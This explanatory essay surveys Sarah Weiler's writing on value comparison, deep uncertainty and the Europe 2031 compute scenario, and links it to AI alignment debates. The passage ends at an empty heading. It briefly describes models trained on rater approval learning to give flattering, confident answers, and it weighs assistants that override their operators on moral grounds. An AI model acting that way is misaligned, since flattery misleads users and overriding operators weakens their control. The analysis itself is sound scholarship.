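# Sarah Weiler on contested values and hidden assumptions, and their bearing on AI alignment

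## What does AI alignment assume about values, and what has Sarah Weiler written about it?

Sarah Weiler is a doctoral researcher at the University of Strathclyde, in Scotland, who studies how governments can make foreign policy when the evidence is inconclusive. Her university profile page, *Sarah Weiler*, gives her research question as "Can there be such a thing as 'evidence-informed foreign policy'?" Much of her public writing appears on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the main discussion site of a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. An older Forum profile lists her as a research analyst at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, but by July 2026 she was introducing herself as a PhD researcher. Weiler (2022), in *A disentanglement project for the nuclear security cause area*, describes trying to work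 out, during a part-time fellowship, which actions would lower the risk of nuclear catastrophe. She could list goals and policies but could not build a causal model of how they would reduce that risk. She therefore reconstructed the reasoning of three organisations: the RAND Corporation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

Weiler continued the nuclear project through the summer of 2022, with ten weeks at the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, and it led to *Cruxes for nuclear risk reduction efforts* (2022). (A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion.) The post starts with how much nuclear risk matters compared with other problems, then moves to which outcome one wants, and then to strategies and individual interventions. Weiler also raises questions about method, including what to do when "no better-than-chance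 answer is available", and urges readers to settle their ethical priorities and methods openly instead of relying on unstated assumptions. She writes about AI mainly in connection with geopolitics. She is one of four compilers of the reading list *China x AI Reference List* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), and her *Europe 2031* (2026) responds to a scenario of the same name about European data centres. In Forum comments she has also questioned attempts to put all welfare on one scale and to assign probabilities under deep uncertainty, where the possible consequences are largely unknown.

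Weiler appears to have published no essay on AI alignment itself, but two of her recurring concerns come up in the alignment debate, usually under other names. One is whether different values can be compared on a single scale. The other is whether a plan that looks technical has already settled a political question.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals or values that people mean them to pursue. This definition leaves open which people and which goals, and writers on the subject disagree about both. They also disagree about the subject's scope. Baum (2025) finds unclear boundaries between alignment, AI safety and machine ethics, three research fields that try to make increasingly autonomous systems behave as they should.

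Part of the alignment problem is technical. Developers need to get a system to follow a given target, check that it has done so, and keep it on target in situations its training never covered. A common training method rewards a model for answers that human raters like. Raters usually like true answers, but they also like confident and flattering ones, and a model can learn to give those instead. This failure is technical because everyone involved wanted true answers.

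The other part is normative, meaning that it concerns what ought to be done or valued. It includes which target the system should have and who should choose it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide the problem the same way, and their topic shows why the normative part needs work of its own. Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge human values by appealing to their evolutionary origins. Suppose people favour relatives over strangers because the habit helped their ancestors leave descendants. Should a powerful machine copy the preference, correct for it, or ask each user? A perfect training method would carry out any of these answers equally well, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

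### Six things an assistant could aim at

The most widely used classification of answers to the normative question comes from Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could be aligned with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests (or well-being) and values. The differences are easier to see in an example. Suppose a landlord tells an AI assistant to write to his tenant and raise the rent as high as it can.

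An assistant that follows *instructions* takes the landlord's words literally. They set no upper limit, so it writes a letter demanding ten times the present rent. An assistant that follows *expressed intentions* works out what the landlord meant, presumably the highest rent that the law allows and the tenant might pay. This requires a good deal of knowledge about rent, law and people, but the assistant still doesn't question what the landlord intends.

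*Revealed preferences* are those that show in a person's behaviour. Every spring for five years, this landlord has drafted a steep rent increase, dreaded the argument and settled for one that matches inflation. The assistant concludes that he cares more about quiet than money, so it asks for the same again. Gabriel points out that this target is weak because people often act against their own interests, and their behaviour gives little guidance about choices they seldom face, such as those in emergencies. *Informed preferences* are meant to address this weakness. They are what the landlord would want if he were rational and knew the facts. The assistant knows that flats in the street stand empty for three months between tenants, and that this tenant has an offer elsewhere. If the landlord knew this too, he would leave the rent unchanged.

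Under *interests or well-being*, the assistant does what is objectively good for the landlord. He is seventy, has enough money and loses sleep over the building, so it drafts a letter to an estate agent, though he didn't ask for one. Somebody also had to give the assistant a theory of what makes a life go well, and philosophers have several. Under *values*, the assistant does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. The tenant has just lost her job, so the assistant may propose a small rent increase, or decline to write the letter the landlord had in mind.

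The assistant could have the same abilities in all six cases, but the standard for a successful letter changes. An engineer who improves the assistant's performance by one standard may make it worse by another.

The tenant's position in the example is worth noticing. Until the last case she matters only as a source of money or trouble, unless the landlord happens to care about her. Daniel Bashir, who goes through Gabriel's list, notes that it concerns one person and one agent. Even the final target needs someone to say whose morality counts when landlord and tenant disagree about what is fair. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* presses the same point against alignment researchers, who often seem to picture a single relevant user, such as the lone passenger in a self-driving car. People are not aligned with each other at any level above the individual, runs the argument, so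 aligning a system with "humans in general" will be very hard. (The post's author put the chance that someone had already considered this at 70% or more.)

In a 2020 paper, Gabriel favours values as the target of alignment but gives up on finding the one true morality to put into machines. He looks instead for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. These might come from existing agreement on human rights, from asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, or from democratic methods of combining views. The task is then to design a fair procedure rather than discover the right values, which seems more tractable. The disagreement remains, however, since a landlord and a tenant who differ about rents may well differ about procedures too.

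Gabriel doubts that the work can be divided cleanly between engineers, who would build a machine that can take any target, and philosophers or voters, who would supply the target afterwards. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system to collect as much reward as possible over time. That suits a morality of producing the greatest total good better than a morality of rights, which forbids some acts whatever they add to the total. Bashir argues that by the time people ask whose values a system should reflect, they are often already working with a system that embeds values and choices. The comparison is with Tom Mullaney's history *The Chinese Typewriter*. A machine designed around one key per letter already favours some scripts over others before anyone uses it.

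### Does one word cover too much?

If the target is so open, perhaps the trouble starts with talk of *the* alignment problem. Grietzer (2024), in *The problem with the word alignment*, makes that case for the AI Objectives Institute, an organisation that wants to direct AI towards human autonomy and flourishing. Grietzer counts six problems that go by the name:

- preventing AI agents from taking over;
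- making the reasoning of AI systems intelligible to people;
- making systems good at the tasks that users or designers specify;
- making sure that AI strengthens human agency and does not erode it;
- getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function, that is, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much people want them;
- getting good long-term results for society as a whole.

These overlap, but progress on one need not bring progress on the rest. Anyone who treats one as central is assuming a theory about how it relates to the other five, but can leave that theory unstated because all six are called "alignment". Grietzer's example is a familiar dispute. Many mainstream researchers count making a model more reliable at its tasks as alignment work, while people who worry mainly about takeover reply that this only makes models more capable. Both sides have a view on whether reliability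 helps prevent takeover, and they should be arguing about that.

The essay mainly criticizes what Grietzer calls the Berkeley Model, after a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Under this model, advanced AI agents either have learned a human utility function or will try to take over. Teaching agents human values would therefore be both necessary to avoid takeover and sufficient for a good future, and every other problem on the list would be part of that one.

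Grietzer disputes three assumptions behind the model. The first is that the technique for giving an agent values works the same way whatever the values are. Gabriel's point about reinforcement learning already counts against this. The second is that AI can't be made reliably beneficial without learning human values. That seems too strong, at least for systems with narrow tasks and little reach, such as a program that schedules trains. The third is that the economic and political setting matters little to how things turn out. But if every landlord in a city had an assistant that faithfully served its owner's informed preferences, rents might rise together and push tenants out, even though no assistant had misread anyone or disobeyed an order. Better value-learning by each assistant would not fix this, because the harm comes from who has assistants and what the market lets them do.

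The criticism matters when the loose use of "alignment" affects decisions. For example, a company may report progress on "alignment", and readers may take a result about task reliability as reassurance about takeover or about society. Otherwise, a field can manage well enough with a loose name, as medicine treated infections without a sharp definition of health. Grietzer also grants that technical researchers rely on the Berkeley Model less than they once did, but holds that it still shapes discussions of strategy.

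A position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) makes the stronger claim that work serving one conception of alignment can harm another. Researchers could work on merely different conceptions separately and combine the results, but if the conceptions conflict, somebody has to choose between them. For example, training the assistant to carry out the landlord's intentions better also makes it more effective against the tenant. Training it to refuse on moral grounds protects her, but it also produces a system that sometimes overrides the person in charge, which researchers who fear takeover want less of. How often such conflicts arise in practice is an empirical question, but this hypothetical example shows that "more aligned" may have no meaning until someone specifies what the system should be aligned with.

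### The case for leaving values open

Many alignment researchers would answer that they know this and have deliberately narrowed their aim to intent alignment. The best-known statement of that aim is *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) by the researcher Paul Christiano, which calls an AI system aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. By this definition, a system that tries to help but misjudges the facts is aligned but incompetent, while one that understands what the operator wants but works towards something else is misaligned, however skilled it is.

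On this view, the choice of values comes after the ability to direct AI, and should. If a parliament, a company or a panel of philosophers settled on the right values for AI, the decision would change nothing, however wise or democratic it was, unless people could get actual systems to act on it. People therefore need the ability to direct AI under nearly every answer to the normative question, and researchers can work on it while the answer remains in dispute. This ability also leaves room for mistakes, since an operator who comes to regret a goal can replace it.

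*What is it to solve the alignment problem* defines success similarly. One of its conditions is that people can elicit a significant portion of the benefits that superintelligent AI agents, systems far more capable than humans, could provide. The condition does not specify what people should ask these systems for.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks researchers have forgotten about values, but it is weaker as a claim to neutrality. In the discussion of *AI Alignment, Philosophical Pluralism, and the Relevance of Non-Western Philosophy*, one participant worried that building a machine that "follows common sense" might be about as hard as defining the good, because common sense includes social and moral sense. Another disagreed and gave two reasons for thinking common sense is the easier target, neither of which would apply to learning human values. Whoever is right about the difficulty,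 common sense does seem to include social and moral content. When the assistant takes "as high as it can" to mean "as high as the law allows", it draws on shared norms that the landlord never mentioned. Intent is also less definite than it sounds. It is close to Gabriel's expressed intentions, but it moves towards informed preferences whenever the operator would object on learning what the system was about to do, and somebody has to decide how far it may move.

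The larger gap is that intent alignment doesn't settle who the operator should be. An uncontrollable system serves nobody, which is a reason to want control, but it doesn't establish whether the user, the business that deploys the system, the developer or a government should have that control. Their wishes conflict often enough that a developer must rank them, and the ranking is a normative decision even if it appears in a technical document. Intent alignment also gives no standing to people who are affected by the system but don't operate it. A tenant affected by a landlord's system, for example, has to rely on the landlord's goodwill or the law.

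Postponing the choice of values is also risky. It works only if the choice is still open later and the people who should take part in it still have some power to do so. If a few operators gain a large advantage from AI that obeys them, they may end up choosing for everyone else. Defenders of intent alignment can fairly say that politics and law should prevent this. But then the argument for working on control first depends on a prediction that politics and law will keep up, and alignment research does not provide that prediction.

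*De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* goes further. The post, which its author calls "mostly vibes", takes intent alignment to be the guiding aim of AI safety and questions what entitles today's humans to shape the far future when they are so unsure about their own values. It recommends slowing AI progress and deliberately keeping the goals of highly general AI systems narrow, so that the long-term future stays plural and open-ended. That would lower the stakes of choosing badly, but someone would still have to decide how narrow those goals should be and enforce the limit on developers who disagree.

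## Can values be compared, added up or predicted?

Weiler has doubts about choosing between outcomes by measuring how good each would be for everyone it affects, adding up the results and picking the largest total. Many effective altruists compare charities and causes in roughly this way, and people might also use it to settle disagreements about what an AI system should aim at. Weiler expressed these doubts most clearly in a 2026 exchange about malaria donations, which did not concern AI.

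The exchange took place during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), which ran from 17 to 23 August. Cluelessness here means that nobody can tell whether an action makes the world better or worse overall, because its unforeseen effects may outweigh the intended ones. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises an argument that people are in this position and asks for critiques. One premise is that preferring an action on impartial grounds requires reason to think that an idealised evaluator, able to take in all the consequences, would expect more total welfare from it. DiGiovanni argues that people cannot meet this standard in real choices.

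James Aitchison agrees that the comparison is out of reach, and concludes that the standard is wrong. In *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, Aitchison adds that even an evaluator who knew every fact about human happiness, fish pain and insect experience might find no common scale for them. A single welfare ranking has four requirements, all of which are in dispute even among utilitarians:

- *Cardinal measurement*: the scores must show how much better one outcome is than another, as degrees do for temperature, and not only which is better.
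- *Comparison between persons and species*: a unit of welfare must mean the same for two people, and for a person and a fish.
- *Aggregation*: there must be a rule for combining the scores, such as adding them or giving extra weight to the worst off.
- *Population ethics*: there must be a way to rank outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

Weiler quoted this passage in a comment on the post and called it "on point". She thought many discussions in effective altruism would benefit from more caution in comparing causes and interventions, but she did not call such comparisons impossible.

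### How a change of scale changes the winner

A made-up example shows why comparison between persons causes so much trouble. Two people, A and B, score two options, X and Y.

| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 3 | 1 |
| Person B | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |
| Total with B's scores multiplied by ten | 3 | 11 |

At first X wins by 3 to 2. If B's scores are multiplied by ten, Y wins by 11 to 3, and Y wins with any factor above two. B's behaviour can't reveal the right factor, because it shows only how B ranks options and gambles, and those rankings are the same under every factor.

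One repair is to rescale everyone's scores so that each person's worst option counts as 0 and the best as 1. This produces a tie, but it assumes that A and B have equally much at stake, and nobody knew whether they did. Another is to drop the numbers and use only each person's order of preference. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual orders into a consistent overall ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking each pair of options only by how people order that pair, and preventing any one person's preferences from always deciding the result. Amartya Sen influentially argued that such rules have too little information. Comparisons between people would supply more, but someone would again have to choose B's factor.

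The zero point of the scale also matters when the options lead to different populations. Adding five to both of B's scores doesn't change the ranking in the table, because both totals rise by five. But suppose B will exist only if Y is chosen. X then scores 3 and Y scores 2, and adding five to B's score makes Y win 7 to 3. So somebody has to set the zero point by deciding which lives count as better than no life at all.

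Still, if A and B both preferred X, X would win whatever the factor. Matt Wahl offered a realistic case of this kind in response to Tremlett (2026), *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, which invited Forum users to post quick arguments. Wahl could give 10% of a high income to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in extreme poverty, or take a nice vacation. Wahl argued that the gift is better because, on every plausible theory, an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Wahl admitted having no good justification for ruling out strange chains of events that would reverse the result.

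In the same thread, Vasco Grilo argued that any two states of the world are comparable, because moving one electron a minute distance surely cannot make two states incomparable, and a long enough series of such moves leads from any state to any other. This doesn't follow. Suppose one outcome counts as better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Giving A slightly more is then an improvement, and taking slightly from B is a change for the worse, so the states before and after each step can be compared. But the start and the finish can't be compared, because A has gained and B has lost.

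Grilo also proposed comparing extreme options, such as killing a hundred useful researchers or giving them grants. DiGiovanni agreed that everyone should prefer the grants, all things considered, but denied that this preference has to rest on total consequences. That reply is hard to object to, since most people have other reasons not to kill. DiGiovanni added that obvious cases don't support conclusions about less obvious ones, such as a choice between studying an altruistically irrelevant branch of philosophy and trying to prevent AI misalignment.

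### Deciding without a common scale

Aitchison instead begins with the reasons for and against a particular action, and judges overall welfare only where those reasons can be weighed. The post's example is a gift of £1,000 to an effective anti-malaria charity. The cost to the donor is a clear but modest reason against giving. The chance of saving a child's life, for which there is good statistical evidence, is a strong reason in favour. The child's survival will also affect the economy, politics and later generations, but it is hard to establish whether for better or worse.

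The effects on animals are the hardest to assess. A child who survives may eat meat for decades, and so may the child's descendants. If the animals suffer badly, the harm could be very large, but nobody knows how many extra animals would live, which of them are conscious, or how their pain compares with a human life. Aitchison accepts that the donor may end up clueless about the overall answer, but the donor can still see the reason to help the child, "even if its final weight cannot be determined".

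Weiler liked the refusal to force different reasons onto an artificial common scale, but she could not see how the donor should decide what to do if the benefit to the child has no determinate weight and an overall judgement is possible only when reasons can be weighed. Aitchison had written that a mere possibility is not enough to create a reason. Weiler asked whether the "deeply indeterminate" harm to animals was a mere possibility, to be disregarded, or whether it counted, and if so, how much.

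In reply, Aitchison said that Weiler had identified the main issue the essay left open. Aitchison has in mind a practical process like ordinary deliberation, in which people identify the reasons, check how well the evidence supports them, compare their size where possible, and see whether the answer stays the same under different reasonable weightings. Sometimes one reason will clearly dominate, but in other cases the decision will stay unresolved.

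The last test can settle some choices. In the table, X wins whenever the factor for B's scores is below two. If reasonable people put the factor somewhere between a half and one and a half, they can choose X without agreeing on a number. If their range runs from one to ten, the test doesn't settle the choice. The malaria gift looks like the second kind of case, given how little anyone knows about the animals, but the donor must still either give the money or keep it.

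Aitchison gave a more definite answer about animals in reply to another commenter, who had described a way of setting aside whatever one is clueless about. If the saved children are in one group and all animals are in another, setting aside the animals makes the gift good. But if the first group contains the animals those children will eat, and the second contains everything else, including the children, setting aside the second group makes the gift bad. Aitchison replied that the essay proposes no such grouping, and that saving lives leads to more meat-eating by a clear causal route, so the harm to animals is a genuine reason. The donor then has genuine reasons both for and against the gift, but no way to weigh them. Aitchison conceded that how to count and weigh separate reasons remains an open question.

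Aitchison later suggested that a reason might still guide action even when no overall verdict is available. This could allow the donor to act on the best-supported reason and give the money. As a general policy, however, acting on the best-supported reason would favour whoever is easiest to study, and so would favour people over fish.

Jim Buhler's story *The Train to Arbitraryland* suggests a more gradual approach. It starts with a clear case, a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, and adds sources of uncertainty one by one to find the point where a preference is no longer justified and the choice becomes arbitrary. Weiler thought the analogy was promising but had no immediate view on where that point is.

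### Probabilities for events without precedent

Weiler had earlier faced much the same question she put to Aitchison. In 2022 she argued that work on nuclear risk should try to prevent any use of nuclear weapons in war, instead of focusing on the worst wars or on preparing for their aftermath. One of her reasons was that nobody can say how likely each possible outcome of a single nuclear attack is, because there is almost no relevant data and no reliable theory for deriving the odds.

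In the discussion below the essay, Weiler said that assigning probabilities to consequences first requires a reasonably full list of them and a clear description of each, and that she had neither. She preferred to acknowledge the gaps and decide with them in mind. Oscar Delaney, a commenter, did not think this gave people a workable method. Delaney noted that predicting whether a start-up will succeed is also very complex, yet investors regularly do it and some make more money than others. Delaney expected people who give up probabilities to do systematically worse than people who make their best guess and keep track of how unsure they are.

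Weiler answered that investors, unlike nuclear strategists, make many bets and get reliable, repeated feedback. She accepted that forecasters do better on average when they use probabilities, if the question is well defined and will soon have an answer. Her dispute with Delaney was over the quality of decisions, which she thinks does not always match skill at prediction.

Delaney proposed training one group in probability and calibration, giving another a curriculum of Weiler's choice, and comparing their forecasts a year later. Delaney admitted that this test was skewed towards probabilities, since the forecasts would themselves be probabilities. Weiler could think of no other way to settle the matter, and said that being unable to run such a test on her questions was a main reason she called them deeply uncertain.

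A forecaster named Peter, writing with the Forum user Jhrosenberg, offers a possible middle course. Peter calls nuclear war close to a textbook case of uncertainty without past statistics, but thinks that breaking the problem into parts makes it easier. A forecaster can first estimate how likely conventional fighting between NATO and Russia is, and then how likely nuclear use would be if it broke out. Some history can inform the first estimate, because the two sides have long confronted each other and mostly avoided direct combat. This method helps in estimating the chance of nuclear war, but it helps much less with Weiler's question about the aftermath, because even the parts of that question have little history to draw on.

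The dispute became more concrete over moral hazard, the worry that preparing for a disaster weakens the effort to prevent it. Governments might fear nuclear war less if they had a plan to feed people through a nuclear winter, when soot would block sunlight and crops would fail. One commenter had estimated this effect in a journal article. Research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll about tenfold, and arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended. The commenter estimated that potential damage fell by about 10%, because the warheads removed would have hit less populated targets. Dividing that 10% by the rise of roughly 1,000% in perceived harm gives 0.01, so moral hazard would reduce a food plan's benefit by about 1%.

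Weiler rejected nearly every step. She saw no strong reason to credit the research with the 20% cut, and no basis for guessing what governments would have done if they had also had a food plan. She also thought fear of nuclear winter might restrain leaders in a crisis, an effect the commenter had dismissed as unlikely. But these objections don't show that 1% is too low. If the research had little to do with the cuts, the moral hazard would be even smaller. Because the commenter wrote the steps down, Weiler could say exactly which ones she doubted, which is an advantage of explicit estimates.

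Weiler generally criticizes cost-effectiveness estimates because they require a value and a probability for every relevant consequence, and may draw attention away from consequences nobody has listed. But she agreed that an estimate can be informative if its result is stark and holds when the inputs change. She accepted the commenter's article on food supplies as an example, and agreed that preparing for food shortages was feasible, at least in the United States. She still gave priority to preventing nuclear war, because hunger is only one of the conditions people would face after it.

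Delaney also asked whether Weiler had reached her conclusion first and found the arguments afterwards. Weiler said she had felt the aversion before she had the arguments, and added a footnote to the essay saying so. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it matters more than usual here because she could not really imagine evidence that would remove her worries about moral hazard. An intuition that no evidence could change is at least as hard to check as the estimates she distrusts. Weiler thought that people have to fall back on basic beliefs about how the world works, as they often do in disputes about AI strategy.

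### The values of people not yet born

Weiler is also sceptical about predicting values. *Predicting what future people value* opens with the view, which its author wants to reject, that trying to predict our descendants' values is a waste of time because they will either be similar to ours or be unpredictable. Weiler quoted the passage and said she was "strongly drawn" to this view even after reading the case against it, though she looked forward to more of the argument.

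The post's author called the position "very ill-informed". Values have changed a good deal through history, and earlier writers had identified some forces that might steer them, such as competition to colonise space, which could favour ruthless values over compassionate ones. When a reader asked what the field had achieved, the author pointed to such considerations and did not claim any successful predictions. The author later became more sympathetic to a version of the view that had attracted Weiler. The post does allow one fairly credible way for future values to stay close to present ones, in which people develop a very capable AI within the next few decades and it locks in today's values.

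## Do proposals about AI hide value judgements behind technical claims?

Weiler's main piece of writing on AI policy also concerns a view of the future, the scenario Europe 2031, which a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published in June 2026. It tells the story of Caroline, an official at the European Commission, and her friend Christian, an entrepreneur in San Francisco, as Europe falls so far behind in AI that it can no longer shape its own future. The early chapters retell real events from 2025 and 2026, and the rest is fiction. In 2029 the United States runs short of compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models, and starts rationing its most advanced AI by country. Most of Europe loses half of the compute it gets from American cloud companies. Foreign firms buy up European industry, welfare costs climb and the euro comes under pressure.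 By 2031 Washington is demanding control of ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips.

The authors think Europe can avoid this by making itself indispensable, and their most ambitious recommendation is to bring tens of gigawatts of compute to Europe. Europe would create dedicated economic zones, speed up permits and invite American companies to help build the data centres. In return, the data centres would stay under European jurisdiction and Europe would get guaranteed access to the best models. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, co-author Maximilian Negele said that sovereignty depends on whether somebody else can suddenly cut off something you rely on. The data centres would protect Europe, he explained, because it could threaten to shut them down if Washington threatened to withhold its models.

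Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute and proposes raising this to 15% by 2031. It projects that the world total will grow more than tenfold by then, to about 370 gigawatts, so Europe's 15% would be roughly 55 gigawatts. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike Kaltheuner calculates that running this much continuously would take about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024. *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will reach almost 21 gigawatts on existing plans, so the proposal would add the other 34, or about 300 terawatt-hours a year.

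Weiler responded on 18 July with an essay that she called tentative and wrote in three or four hours. She shares the authors' frustration with European institutions and thinks the scenario may do some good, but she objects to how it makes its case. Although she doubts numerical estimates, she calls it inevitable that anyone who recommends a policy will make value judgements and guess at facts nobody has established. But she wants authors to state those judgements where readers can dispute them, and a story presents them as events. In the 2029 chapter, for example, Washington rations AI, and the reader wonders what Europe should have done about it instead of asking whether it would happen.

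Weiler describes two other stories that she thinks are just as hard to rule out. In one, Europe sacrifices its standards to build data centres, neglects global efforts to slow AI down, and remains as exposed to American pressure as before. In the other, developers quickly copy advances in the best models into cheaper ones, so losing access to the best models does little harm. Each story would support a different policy. Weiler concludes that the paper's choice of story reflects a worldview that puts quick gains from deregulation above longer-term social and environmental risks, treats global competition as inevitable, and accepts the dangers of rapid AI development.

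### Four assumptions behind the data centres

Europe 2031 assumes that more data centres would make Europe harder to coerce even while the leading AI companies remain American. This is an empirical question about who could hurt whom. A commenter called pmanen asked how a data centre in Ireland could be a step towards a stronger Europe if its chips, models, cloud software and management were all American. Negele answers that sovereignty comes from mutual dependence, in which each side can hurt the other. But Europe would badly hurt itself if it carried out a threat to switch off the data centres. In the epilogue, Caroline says that 15 or 20% of the world's compute would have been enough to serve most European customers, so a government that switched the data centres off would cut off its own firms and hospitals. Washington could withhold the next model while leaving the data centres in place.

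Kaltheuner argues that the scenario refutes its own remedy, because in the story Washington halves Europe's compute as a routine response to scarcity. That doesn't quite follow, since the story's Europe never built the extra data centres. Jahangir recounts that, within days of publication, the real US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to restrict access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States. The authors had expected something like this in 2029. The order supports their fear of dependence, but nobody has yet tested whether data centres would make Europe safer.

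Weiler also thinks Europe 2031 assumes that the build-out would not speed up AI development, or that faster development would be acceptable. The first assumption is empirical and the second is normative. Europe 2031 does support the first by arguing that chip suppliers already work close to full capacity, so a chip that goes to Europe is one that doesn't go elsewhere. So it expects the American share of world compute to fall by around nine percentage points and the total to stay about the same. A footnote adds that European sites might bring data centres online sooner, but that the size and even the direction of this effect are unclear.

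The epilogue makes that footnote more important. Caroline explains that the American companies had plenty of money but wanted speed, since opening one data centre a month earlier was worth billions to them. She therefore proposed cutting permit times from two years to three months. If Europe is selling speed, at least some chips will probably be in use sooner than otherwise.

The authors don't seem comfortable with the pace of AI either. Caroline says she would have slowed it down if she could, and that with real leverage Europe might have forced the United States and China to slow down or at least to talk. Weiler is right that the proposal could add to the danger, but wrong to suggest that the authors have stopped caring about it. Others reject the plan because of this danger. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told a conference in Leuven that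 Europe should not copy the American model "because of the safety consequences", as The Parliament Magazine reported in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*.

The next assumption on Weiler's list, that material assets are the only real instrument of power, is empirical, and she overstates how far the authors hold it. They also recommend a coalition with countries such as Norway, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and suggest that mediating between Washington and Beijing could become its most important role. In the story, the EU tries to use its "trade bazooka" to win better access to AI, but too few member states vote for it. Still, the coalition's bargaining power would come largely from compute, chip supplies and talent, and Kaltheuner points out that its members would also be competing with Europe for the same chips. Unlike Weiler, the authors don't count Europe's power to regulate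 AI as a source of influence in any of their five recommendations.

Finally, Weiler questions the story's assumption that the conflict is between countries, when it might be between a few very powerful companies and everybody else. The assumption is both empirical and normative, because it concerns who will hold power and whose interests belong together. In the story, the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories. Although this looks like America beating Europe, Americans also protest against AI, and their government has to calm them with job guarantees and cash payments. A laid-off worker in Stuttgart may have more in common with one in Detroit than with the shareholders of a German firm that profits from AI.

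The authors do worry about companies. They describe a handful of people in San Francisco, Washington and Beijing deciding humanity's future by 2031, and plainly mean this to alarm the reader. Yet their main remedy would bring some of the largest companies in as partners. An American data centre under European law is a useful bargaining chip to someone who mainly fears the American government, but someone who mainly fears the companies will see that Europe has helped one of them grow.

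### Strength first, aims later?

A commenter called EffectiveAdvocate thought Weiler was holding the scenario to the wrong standard, because it is meant to change minds and inspire action, like a fire alarm rather than a fire-safety report. Weiler largely agreed, but said that stories need analysis alongside them because ill-considered action is worse than no action. That is also an assumption, since if the scenario is right about the next five years, a Europe that waits for better analysis may lose the means to act on it. The fire alarm comparison has a weakness too, because an alarm only gets people out of the building, whereas the scenario also recommends a particular response.

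Weiler thought the epilogue left readers with the message that Europe knows what it must do, however painful. The text partly supports her reading. In 2034 an AI interviewer asks Caroline about her years in Brussels, and she describes a trade-off. Europe could temporarily suspend its rules for one sector and save its social model elsewhere, or keep the rules everywhere and see that social model collapse. She favoured suspending them, but she isn't certain that politicians should have followed her advice, because populists might have replaced them and made things worse. The epilogue therefore states the value judgement openly, along with a serious doubt about it. But the interviewer then tells Caroline he doesn't believe this careful account is her real view. She ends in tears, insisting that it could have been done and that nobody tried, and most readers will probably remember her anger better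 than her earlier doubt.

The FAQ for Europe 2031 (2026) is more cautious than the story. It states that the storyline is not a prediction, that the authors "almost certainly got things wrong" and that they do not want to use fiction to deflect criticism. Weiler acknowledged that the supporting material was more nuanced, but expected many readers to read only the story. Her complaint is therefore fairer as a criticism of the story than of the whole project.

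EffectiveAdvocate asked whether Weiler had seen less debate since the scenario came out. Weiler could not say, since she was not in Brussels and thought it too early to tell. She was confident that stories can obscure policy debates, but had no reference to hand. Kaltheuner, who attended many closed-door meetings about the scenario, reports that within weeks the discussion moved from how Europe could achieve sovereignty to how it could get access to the best models, whatever it took. This is one critic's impression, but it is close to what Weiler feared.

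EffectiveAdvocate's stronger defence was that the authors had narrowed their subject on purpose. In the Europe 2031 FAQ, they argue that Europe needs agency to do anything, including reducing the risks of AI, which they think could at worst lead to human extinction. People who disagree about what Europe should do with its strength can still agree that it needs some. Defenders of intent alignment reason similarly when they put the ability to direct AI before the choice of values.

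Weiler accepted agency as a goal but replied that means and ends are hard to separate in practice. One author had confirmed to her that a massive build-out of compute was broadly the scenario's main message. Such a build-out might speed up the most advanced AI, give more power to the American companies that pay for it, and weaken the European rules that could otherwise restrain them. It would also use money and attention that could go to other responses.

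Suppose Europe has its 55 gigawatts in 2031 and then decides that AI should slow down. By then, towns depend on the data centres for tax revenue, pension funds have invested in them, and the American partners have contracts for electricity. Europe could still slow down, but doing so would cost far more than it would have in 2026.

This doesn't count against every way of gaining strength. The authors complain that most European civil servants are not allowed to use the most advanced AI systems at work. Allowing this would make governments more capable without committing Europe to much else. Weiler therefore needs to show, for each measure, which aims it would damage and how.

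David Mathers, another commenter, asked her to do so for her claim that a build-out could sacrifice regional standards. Weiler admitted that she had done no serious research on the subject and was expressing a general worry about political economy. Her concern was that strict environmental and labour rules make large projects slower and more expensive, so companies lobby against them, and talk of competitiveness then makes the companies' interests look like everyone's. She expected the same to happen with data centres, and perhaps with rules on AI itself.

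She could have found better support in the scenario, where Caroline wants to remove every bureaucratic obstacle to building. *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box*, a Tech Policy Press article, also offers some support. It describes an investigation into the EU's system for tracking the energy and water that data centres use. After industry lobbying, the EU added a confidentiality clause that lets companies keep the figures for individual sites from the public. Lobbying weakened this rule, but the rule concerns disclosure and does not limit pollution or protect workers. pmanen cited the EU's recent "Omnibus" proposals to loosen its digital rules, which American technology companies had lobbied for. EffectiveAdvocate replied that these are separate from faster permits for data centres, and pmanen called this a fair point.

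Weiler made a similar concession in a 2026 discussion of systemic change, when a commenter challenged the idea of "addressing a root cause". She agreed that the idea is ill-defined and gave women's suffrage as an example. Laws kept women from voting, but beliefs about women kept those laws in place, and something must have sustained the beliefs. Calling one of these the root cause may reflect what the speaker wants to change more than how the causes fit together.

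### Is there a race to win?

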